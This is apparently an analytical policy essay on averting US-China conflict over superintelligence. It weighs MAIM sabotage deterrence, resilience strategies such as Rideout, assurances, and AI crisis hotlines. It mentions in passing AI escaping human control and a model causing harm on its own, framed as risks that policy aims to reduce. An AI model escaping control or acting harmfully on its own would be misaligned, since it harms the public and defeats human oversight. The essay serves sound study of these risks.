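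Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to demand inspections. The first argument is true but does not answer the objection, because MAIM requires governments to act on what they think they see. Abecassis finds the second argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening a rival that has crossed it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis points out that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

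### A case: the new data centre

Suppose Chinese analysts see in satellite photographs that an American company is finishing a data centre that will draw a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It could hold 800,000 AI chips if it had the same ratio of chips to power as Nebius's Finnish centre. The photographs show the power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the company will use the chips to answer customers' questions, train its next commercial model or run thousands of agents that design their own successors. The company could also switch between these uses without changing anything visible from above.

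The analysts first put the chance of a recursion at 10 per cent. Then an informant in the company reports that one has started. Such an informant would report a recursion 80 per cent of the time if one had started, and 20 per cent of the time if none had, because engineers boast and rumours spread. The report raises the chance of a recursion to about 31 per cent, so it is still probably wrong. A second informant of the same quality would raise the chance to 64 per cent, but only if he had not heard the same rumour.

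In the case with one informant, Beijing asks Washington what the centre is for. Washington says it is commercial, as it would whether or not that were true. Beijing then demands an inspection and hints at consequences, and the company refuses. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival rejects transparency and hardens its project despite warnings, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a harmless company might also refuse, to protect its trade secrets and perhaps its Pentagon contracts. If 90 per cent of guilty owners and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, the refusal raises the chance of a recursion only from 31 to 40 per cent. Guards and extra cyber defences would be equally ambiguous, since any owner who had just been threatened would want them.

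If Beijing waits and the recursion is real, it may lose its last chance to act. If it disrupts the centre's power supply and the centre was only serving customers, it will have attacked American civilian infrastructure for nothing, and the company will probably move its most sensitive work somewhere harder to find. Arnold describes the same two errors from the American side. Washington might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a bid for superintelligence when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud service, or it might overlook a new model design that mattered far more than the chips.

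More spying would help Beijing, but an inspection agreement made before Beijing became suspicious would help more. If both countries already admitted inspectors to every site above a certain size, refusing them would break a rule, and few innocent owners would have a reason to refuse. The MAIM proposal also calls for inspections of this kind. The case suggests that they need to be in place before any threats are made.

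### Could sabotage stop a project in time?

A government that correctly detects a recursion still has to stop it before superintelligence arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a recursion would take months to years in most projections. Abecassis replies that some people find a much faster one plausible, and that waiting for automated researchers to start work leaves almost no margin for error. Suppose an intelligence service needs three months to notice a recursion and two more to become confident, and its government takes another month to decide. The saboteurs would then have six months to act if the recursion takes a year, and no time if it takes six months.

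It is also doubtful whether a state could carry out the sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published days after the proposal, challenged MAIM's credibility. Mazarr restates the argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the number of targets, but argue that an attacker has other options. The largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting all this would take money and time that a state racing to build superintelligence would rather spend on AI.

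That is a good argument against the view that AI projects are invulnerable. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites support it, although those targets were in neighbouring countries, not across an ocean. But the most fragile part of the American supply chain is in Taiwan, and attacking it could start the large war that MAIM is supposed to avoid.

The objection that sabotage only causes delay is harder to answer. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if someone corrupts the model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread among more owners and types of equipment. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centres or divide training among several sites.

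A single attack on data centres, even a devastating one, would also not hold back a determined state for long, because rapid growth in compute would soon make up most of the loss. Suppose that a country has 100 units of compute, that the total doubles every year, and that a rival destroys 90 units. If the factories keep delivering as planned, the country will have 110 units after a year instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. After two years it will have 310 instead of 400 and be less than five months behind. This example leaves out the research lost in the meantime, and the delay would be much longer if the attacker also stopped chip production.

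Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a rival that pursued superintelligence regardless of the consequences. They think it would still be useful if it slowed the rival down and steered it towards safer methods. A delay of a few months could be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate. Sabotage could sustain a stalemate for years only if the attacks continued, and by then the two countries would be in open conflict.

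### Would a government carry out the threat?

MAIM depends on a willingness to attack a nuclear power, which can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The power-grid example that Hendrycks and Khoja use to defend vague red lines supports this objection. If fear of American retaliation has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it could also keep them from sabotaging data centres.

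Another obstacle is that most governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. When Jacob Stokes of CNAS proposed in September 2026 that Washington prepare for such strikes, an article in the Chinese news outlet Guancha accused him of pushing technological competition straight towards a hot war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject the RAND charge that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive, because they see sabotage as self-defense against an aggressor seeking total dominance. On whether officials will take the danger seriously, they point out that intelligence services and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing attacks on it, so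 they need little excuse to do so.

This last point is convincing for the lower rungs of the ladder. China or the United States would no doubt break into the other's AI companies, and perhaps damage something if it could do so quietly. But the point does not show that either would fire missiles. MAIM therefore has a gap, because the threats that governments would readily carry out can probably only slow a project, while the threats that might stop one are hard to believe. Gradual escalation could narrow this gap by showing resolve, as Delaney suggests, but it would also give the target time to move its most important work and prepare its own response.

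### Would restraint be rewarded?

A threat works only if the person threatened can escape it by complying. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that stopping will keep him safe. Rehman and colleagues find that MAIM offers little such assurance. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its programme ends up essentially as badly off as one that suffers a successful attack, since both lose the programme. A threatened state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

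Suppose a state values success at 100, halting at 0 and a failed bid at −10 because of the wasted effort. Sabotage would deter it only if the chance of sabotage working were above about 91 per cent. If failure also brought punishment that lowered its value to −100, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

A state can deter an act by denial, which makes the act likely to fail, or by punishment, which makes it harmful to the state that attempts it, whether or not it succeeds. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, because sabotage cannot guarantee failure. He regards punishment as much more dangerous than denial, though he grants that cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk of failure than such calculations suggest.

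Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that a large first-mover advantage would push governments to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI to keep the other side from deploying first. MAIM could then increase the danger of losing control, one of the two dangers it was designed to reduce.

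Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer, which is to direct the heaviest threats at the riskiest methods, above all the recursion. A state could then avoid those threats by developing AI more slowly with people in charge. It would keep its programme, so the RAND argument that it has nothing to lose would no longer apply. This is probably the strongest part of their reply, but it works only if outsiders can tell the safer method from the riskier one, which raises the problem of observation again.

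For the threat to deter, the rival making it must also hold back its own AI development. Delaney expects that Washington would be much more willing to slow down if Beijing accepted limits on its own AI, and would probably escalate if Beijing sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself. Even then, cheap covert sabotage might continue after both had agreed to stop, and a state that is attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, the two countries sabotaged each other steadily and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

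### Would states sabotage each other anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest defence of MAIM is that states are tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone makes it a doctrine. They argue that the false alarms and hasty attacks critics warn of come from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM is meant to impose some order on what states would do anyway. Without that order, they fear, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war.

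The motive for sabotage does not depend on MAIM, since it comes from the fear of a lasting shift in power. It is less clear how strong that motive is today. Mazarr sees little sign that either government expects a sudden moment of strategic defeat, and Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to halt AI progress. Secret operations may have gone unnoticed, but when so little action is visible, the motive does not prove that a sabotage regime is inevitable.

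A doctrine would also change what governments do. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece by MAIM's proponents, calls on the United States to state clearly its position on rivals' destabilising projects. A president who had publicly threatened sabotage would lose credibility by ignoring a suspected violation, even if the evidence were weak. Military staffs would prepare the attacks, and rivals would discover some of the preparations. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A public commitment to act on the fear behind that balance would make an attack more likely, although Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that the fear would exist without MAIM.

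Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work as its designers predict, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks succeeded, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

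The figures are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points would lift the result to 39 per cent. The original figures also imply a 17 per cent chance, which Delaney does not calculate, that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. So even someone who finds MAIM fairly plausible should expect about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes.

Governments can adopt the less dangerous parts of the proposal separately. They could discuss which kinds of AI research would alarm them most and agree on inspections before a suspicious site appears, without announcing that they are ready to attack one. Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed making the AI industry better able to withstand attack (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). A government cannot fully pursue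 both that approach and MAIM, because MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage.

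## Can resilience and reassurance remove the motive to strike first?

A government is most tempted to attack a rival's AI programme when it believes that the rival's lead will ruin it and that force can stop the programme in time. Resilience and reassurance can change those beliefs without threatening anyone's research. A state that can cope with its rival's AI has less to fear from waiting, and a programme that would survive an attack is a poor target. Together, resilience and reassurance could probably remove much of the motive for a first strike if AI advances slowly enough for governments to adapt, but they would do much less to calm a government that expected its rival to pull away within months.

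### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

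Proposals for resilience and reassurance draw on Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The most important was probably a change in where the two countries kept their weapons. In the 1950s, most American nuclear bombers were kept at fairly few airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that even a large arsenal might not deter an enemy if it could not survive such an attack. By the early 1960s, the United States had missile submarines at sea and Minuteman missiles in underground silos, so a president who received a doubtful warning had much less reason to fire before finding out whether it was true.

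The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a government suspects that a rival is about to cripple its data centres and military networks. It would suffer 20 units of harm if it started a war now, and 50 if it waited and the rival attacked. It does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. If backup sites and spare communications reduced the harm from an attack to 10, it should wait even if it was sure the attack was coming.

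Resilience also makes a preventive attack less attractive. In the earlier worked example, the declining state attacks only if it has at least a 45 per cent chance of success. If it must disable three sites and has an 80 per cent chance with each, its chance of disabling all three is about half, so an attack is just worthwhile. With five sites, any one of which could carry on the work, the chance falls to about a third, and the state waits. But five sites that share a power line or a piece of software may be no better than one. Amazon's customers in the Gulf found that neighbouring data centres can fail together.

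Countermeasures raise the value of waiting. If the declining state expects its defences to let it keep 30 per cent of the future instead of 20, waiting is worth 3.7 instead of 2.8. An attack would then need a 77 per cent chance of success to be worth as much.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes countermeasures that could be taken before AGI exists. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he thinks the United States could make its own and its partners' missiles there much safer with the methods that protect nuclear forces. He also recommends backup communications. An enemy whose AI was better at finding targets would then gain less from finding any one of them.

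Frelinger and Mueller also want new organisations to speed up the American response, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review of Rideout. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would help to produce countermeasures. The reviewer finds this proposal inconsistent with Frelinger and Mueller's criticism that MAIM assumes governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI.

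The two tasks differ more than the reviewer acknowledges. A rival has to test a new drone swarm, manufacture it and train people to use it, which gives spies and satellites much more to find than a training run does. A false alarm would also be far less serious. Under Rideout, it would lead the United States to waste money on a countermeasure, whereas under MAIM it could lead to an attack on a data centre. Cyber weapons are harder to detect, because they leave few traces before someone uses them.

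Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A president who wanted to race and one who wanted a pause could both adopt it. The reviewer lists five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI: that the United States will get there first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals will not attack, that the advantage will last and that society will cope with the disruption. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being right, all five would hold only about one time in six. But staying neutral on speed does not reduce the danger of losing control of AI, since a spare data centre does not protect against a system that has escaped from the first one.

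### What does protection involve?

Karl Mueller's contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes several ways to protect an AI industry. A state can intercept attacks, hide or disguise targets, harden them, or duplicate them and prepare to rebuild. Some of the duplicates could be in allied countries. Hardening takes different forms for different targets, since data centres need thick roofs to protect them from missiles, while engineers need protection from bribery.

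Protection also has the drawback that a state pays for most of it in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks, while a threat of retaliation can draw on armed forces the state already has. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender has left exposed, and the most serious weaknesses may not be obvious, so Mueller wants teams to study the American AI industry as an attacker would. He expects companies to resist measures that slow them down unless the government can convince them that the measures are necessary.

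He is most confident about improving the ability to trace attacks. Better tracing helps to deter covert sabotage, because a saboteur who expects to be identified has more to fear, and it gives a rival no new reason to feel threatened. It would also make a government less likely to punish the wrong country for an accident.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr criticises MAIM and proposes a broader alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields and probably by several technical routes. If so, there will be no single moment at which one state can seize control. Even important discoveries would need testing and manufacture, which could take years. He is more worried about a series of smaller shocks, such as a terrorist's pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a model that causes harm on its own.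 Bombing a rival's data centres would not protect against most of these.

Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It would gather as much intelligence as possible about AI in China and elsewhere, and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

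The strategy centres on resilience. Mazarr wants to protect the AI industry and prepare the whole of society for AI-related shocks, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for work with damaged systems. He also wants the United States to be able to retaliate in so many ways that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Resilient Equilibrium therefore still includes a threat of retaliation, but only against a rival that attacks.

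There is good evidence that progress is uneven, such as OpenAI's figures for its agents, but weaker evidence that it is slow, given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expect a sudden shift in power might act on that belief. But he thinks the gradual pace of progress will be obvious enough to keep them calm.

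Parts of the proposal also conflict with each other. A Chinese official would see the United States promise restraint while spying harder on Chinese laboratories and spending heavily on its own. Washington could reduce the conflict by relying more on information that Beijing agreed to provide, but it would be unlikely to give up spying. Mueller warns that when a government's words and actions differ, foreigners will believe the actions and notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

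### What would an assurance have to promise?

A promise not to attack data centres would address only part of what a weaker state fears. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any front-runner quickly looks threatening to states that lack adequate assurances. It recommends cooperating early, sharing the gains, and making development centralised, transparent and subject to oversight.

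A rival would probably first want assurance that its nuclear forces were safe. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Even a government that shared Fearon's doubts about this would want some protection against it. The leading state could promise not to break into its rival's nuclear command networks or build a system that tracks all the rival's missile submarines at once. China's leaders would also want assurance that the United States would not use AI to undermine their rule.

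The weaker state would have a reason to prefer peace if it expected a share of AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth, because it would then lose more by going to war. Mueller mentions joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. He suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if the Chinese expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

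The commitment problem makes all these promises hard to believe, and a new leader could disown even a sincere one. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO governments gave the pledge little weight, and Russia dropped it in 1993. Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem on their own, and sees such promises as a baseline for further measures.

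In the worked example, the declining state can get 4 by fighting and at most 2.8 by waiting. A credible assurance would have to give it something worth at least another 1.2 that the rising state cannot later take back.

The benefits that add most to a rival's power are also harder to take back. A company can cut off a foreign customer who uses its model over the internet, but it cannot recall a model that the customer has downloaded. Chips in a rival's own data centres are similarly hard to recover. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. American policy is moving away from this kind of sharing, since the November rule on remote access restricts even the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

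Repeated dealings offer another way round the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, cheating is each side's best choice if the two meet only once, even though both would do better if both cooperated. If they expect to meet again, each can withhold future benefits from a partner that cheats. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous, depend on good behaviour and leave both sides little reason to break the agreement. But a state that expects AGI to end its dependence on its partner within a year will not worry much about losing those rewards.

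A state might also reassure its rival by leaving itself open to punishment, as MAIM's supporters recommend. Mueller points out that the United States would struggle to do this even if it wanted to, partly because its AI industry is mostly privately owned.

An assurance about nuclear forces is easier to believe than one about sharing wealth, because the weaker state can also take its own countermeasures, such as building decoys, rather than rely entirely on the assurance. A government has no comparable way to guarantee its share of another country's economic growth. Washington and Beijing would therefore do well to start with promises that each could partly enforce by protecting itself.

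### Could a resilient runner-up overtake the winner?

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience could help a country compete, which would be a reason to invest in it even without concern for a rival's fears. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that serious failures were inevitable in systems so complex and closely linked that a fault can spread before anyone understands it. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which did not involve AI agents, cost an estimated $13 billion worldwide.

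Jackson focuses on the benefit a country has left after subtracting the damage. Suppose AGI brings the first country benefits of 100 a year and damage of 90, which leaves 10. A second country gets the same technology three years later but suffers 5 per cent less damage, the same advantage Jackson uses in his own illustration, and so keeps 14.5 a year. Its cumulative net benefit overtakes the first country's less than seven years after it gets the technology.

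The result depends heavily on damage being almost as large as the benefits. If the damage were only 20 a year, the second country would need about 240 years to catch up. Jackson also assumes that the winner cannot keep AGI to itself, and he sets aside the possibility that rivals would try to spoil its gains, which is the main concern of anyone trying to prevent a war. His argument is still useful because it gives leaders a reason to doubt that coming second would be final, and therefore less reason to fight.

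Many of his practical suggestions would also help in a crisis. Companies could limit how quickly their AI agents act and which systems they can reach. Operators of power grids could keep manual controls, and data centres could develop ways to shut down one misbehaving system without switching off the rest. Most of these measures work before anyone knows who caused the trouble. If a grid can recover within hours from a failure that might be an accident or an attack, leaders have more time to learn which it was before they respond.

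Jackson describes his strategy as a complement to Rideout, which covers the period before AGI. His own applies mainly to the longer period in which countries use AGI.

### Would hardening look like preparation for war?

A government that planned to attack would probably protect its own data centres and power grid first, so a rival might find such work alarming. *Analytical Evaluation Report* suggests that Beijing could see American work of this kind as preparation for a breakout, and criticises Frelinger and Mueller for assuming that Chinese leaders share RAND's idea of stability. Mueller's paper partly answers this concern by arguing that most measures that protect an AI industry, unlike most conventional weapons, do little to help a state attack anyone.

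Resilience is a good response to a rival that fears an attack, but a weaker one to a rival that fears being overtaken. A reinforced roof on an American data centre cannot hurt China, but it could take away China's last chance to stop the AI inside. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defence. In 1972 they agreed to limit it, partly because a country that could shield its cities from retaliation might be more willing to strike first, but they continued to harden their missile silos. Backups for hospitals, banks and power companies should alarm a rival much less than a secret bunker for a frontier laboratory. Governments could start with the backups and explain them publicly.

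### Would resilience speed up the race or hide it?

Jackson says openly that resilience supports racing towards more advanced AI, because it hedges against the risks. That is an objection to resilience for anyone who thinks the race itself is the main danger. A government that feels safe from accidents may let companies take more risks. Duplicate sites and tighter security, however, would slow the race by taking money and engineers away from AI development. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly describe Rideout as "relatively low-cost", but the anonymous reviewer doubts this.

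Resilience could also slow the race by making second place more tolerable, which would give governments less reason to cut corners. This works only if leaders believe that second place is tolerable. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but notes that AI companies looking for investors have strong reasons to exaggerate and a much louder voice than the government.

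Dispersal also makes AI harder to inspect. Inspectors who could watch ten large data centres might have to watch 200 small ones, and Mazarr's protective measures include hiding parts of the AI industry. The superpowers partly solved a similar problem with their missile submarines, which they hid at sea but which each side could count, along with their launch tubes, in the other's shipyards and ports. States could similarly declare all their large AI sites and rely on number and distance for protection, though an attacker would then know where to aim. Secret sites would protect AI better but would make a later agreement to limit it much harder to check.

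### What if AI advances too fast?

Resilience gives a state time to respond, but that time is of little use if the rival improves faster than the state can react. Suppose a rival invents a new kind of cyberattack every month and the response agency needs three months to counter each one. The agency will always face about three attacks that it cannot yet stop. *Analytical Evaluation Report* considers this the central weakness of Rideout, since a state might survive the transition to AGI but become irrelevant. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) also allows that AGI could differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader turn a temporary lead into lasting economic dominance.

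Mazarr replies that such a sudden change is unlikely, and Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to be useful whatever course AI takes. Neither reply would satisfy a leader watching a rival's intelligence explosion. Survivable nuclear forces would then be the most valuable form of resilience, because they can deter an invasion without keeping up with the rival's AI in every field. They would not prevent economic decline or stop an AI that had escaped human control. Submarines and secure command systems also take years to build or replace, so a government that waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably be too late to improve them.

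## What can hotlines and other crisis tools do?

Hotlines, advance notice of tests and rules for encounters at sea are meant to prevent wars that start because one government misunderstands what another is doing. They do much less to stop a government that understands its rival well enough and has decided to attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. For that to work, someone has to answer, know what has happened and give the other side a reason to believe them. Past crises between the two countries give little confidence that someone will answer.

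### Which cause of war do they address?

A confidence-building measure gives a rival information it would otherwise have to guess. If one country announces a missile test, the other's radar operators don't have to wonder whether the launch is an attack. A hotline lets countries exchange such information after something unexpected has happened. Rules of behaviour work less directly. If crews normally keep their guns pointed away from foreign ships, a captain who sees a gun swing towards his own ship knows that something has changed. For AI, specialists have also suggested that rivals share incident reports, publish descriptions of their models and test models together for weaknesses.

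Hotlines and other crisis tools address only one of James Fearon's two explanations for war, hidden information, and only the part of it that governments are willing to reveal. They do nothing about the other, the commitment problem. A leader who expects a rival's AGI to leave his country helpless in two years may be wrong, but a call explaining that today's naval movements are an exercise will not change his mind.

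Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the September agreement firmly in this category. The dialogue and the incident channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no enforcement or verification, so she does not count them as arms control. She thinks they could still make accidental escalation less likely. They are also attainable because they are modest. Both governments want the military benefits of AI but worry about how it might affect decisions about nuclear weapons, and a channel lets them act on that worry without giving up any of the benefits.

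Hotlines and other crisis tools can work before or during a crisis. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates "governance regimes", which make AI-powered military crises less likely, from "preparedness regimes", which limit the harm once a crisis has begun.

### What made the Cold War tools useful?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Nikita Khrushchev proposed a way to end the crisis. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was having his replies read on Radio Moscow because the usual diplomatic channels were too slow. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teletype machines rather than telephones. Written messages gave translators time to work and made it harder for a leader to say something rash. Each side wrote in its own language.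 Operators sent test messages every hour, so they were likely to discover a fault before anyone needed the link.

The link was useful in June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Soviet commanders could easily have thought that the United States was entering the war. Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance, though Johnson at least knew what Moscow was objecting to.

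The hotline made no difference in December 1979, because Moscow had already decided to invade Afghanistan and neither side had misread the other. Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the invasion. Leonid Brezhnev lied in reply, saying that the Afghan government had asked for help, though Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies agreed not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships in mock attacks, to use standard signals, and to broadcast warnings of dangerous activities three to five days ahead. *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Sean Lynn-Jones, 1985) reports that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Better relations in the early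 1970s may explain part of the fall, but relations were bad again by the early 1980s, when the lower figure was recorded.

The agreement probably lasted in part because it set no limit on the number of ships or where they could sail, so neither navy had to give up anything it valued. It probably also helped that naval officers met every year, mostly out of public view, to review each incident. They could tell a clumsy manoeuvre from a dangerous one and had professional reasons to keep their crews safe. But the agreement could not settle political disputes. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied their right to be there.

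The agreement has interested people who worry about military AI. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned that the limits of machine learning could increase the risk of inadvertent conflict, and suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. That seems feasible for drones and uncrewed ships, whose positions and courses others can see. It would be much harder for software, because a network operator often can't tell whether an intruding agent is copying files or preparing to delete them.

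### Would anyone in Beijing answer?

The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out how they would notify each other of military crises over the link, by voice or video, to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. In practice, Chinese officials have often been unavailable during crises.

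After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. The American embassy's calls went unanswered for hours. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, complained that the hotline with China had "rung in an empty room". In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined.

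These failures probably had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials may have had no authority to say anything until their leaders had agreed on a position. In 2023 the refusal was deliberate, and the Chinese defence ministry said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese strategists also compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage people to speed. They argue that the US Navy will sail closer to China if it is confident that a telephone call can contain any accident, and that silence keeps the Americans cautious. Better equipment and standing orders for duty officers could fix the lack of authority, but not deliberate silence.

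According to CSIS's *Don't Blink*, the leaders' different habits create another difficulty. Trump likes to deal with Xi directly, whereas Xi prefers envoys to settle matters before the leaders speak. In a crisis, an American president might therefore call before the Chinese side was ready to let its leader answer. CSIS also thinks progress in one channel can help others, since contacts between military officers can take pressure off the leaders.

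Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries have improved lately. The Watch, a military journal, reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed in November 2025 to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. In July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, called communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). But Smith was speaking at the Chinese embassy, at a celebration of the Chinese army's anniversary, where he was unlikely to criticise the relationship. Cordial meetings are also weak evidence that officials will answer the telephone after a collision.

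### What have the two governments agreed on AI?

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to have experts discuss AI risks, and officials met in Geneva the following May, as Lawfare recounts. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This shared principle was valuable, but it did not cover the warning and targeting systems that shape what a leader sees before deciding. The official talks then lapsed. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject.

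Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi Jinping said they would build a constructive relationship of strategic stability. They also agreed to start government talks on AI, which Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes as the first under Trump, and created boards for trade and investment. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls these boards a "management device", because the Board of Trade appears to exclude AI, advanced chips, Taiwan and military technology from its discussions.

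On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that some experts thought the two countries could work together on their shared cybersecurity weaknesses, despite American accusations of AI theft.

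Beijing answered within a week. By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the leaders had agreed on both a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and decided to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders also still differed over rules, since Trump used the occasion to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

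The main source for the promise in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions is Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he presented it as one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it. In Xinhua's account, Xi says more generally that AI must always remain under human control, which could refer to civilian as well as military uses.

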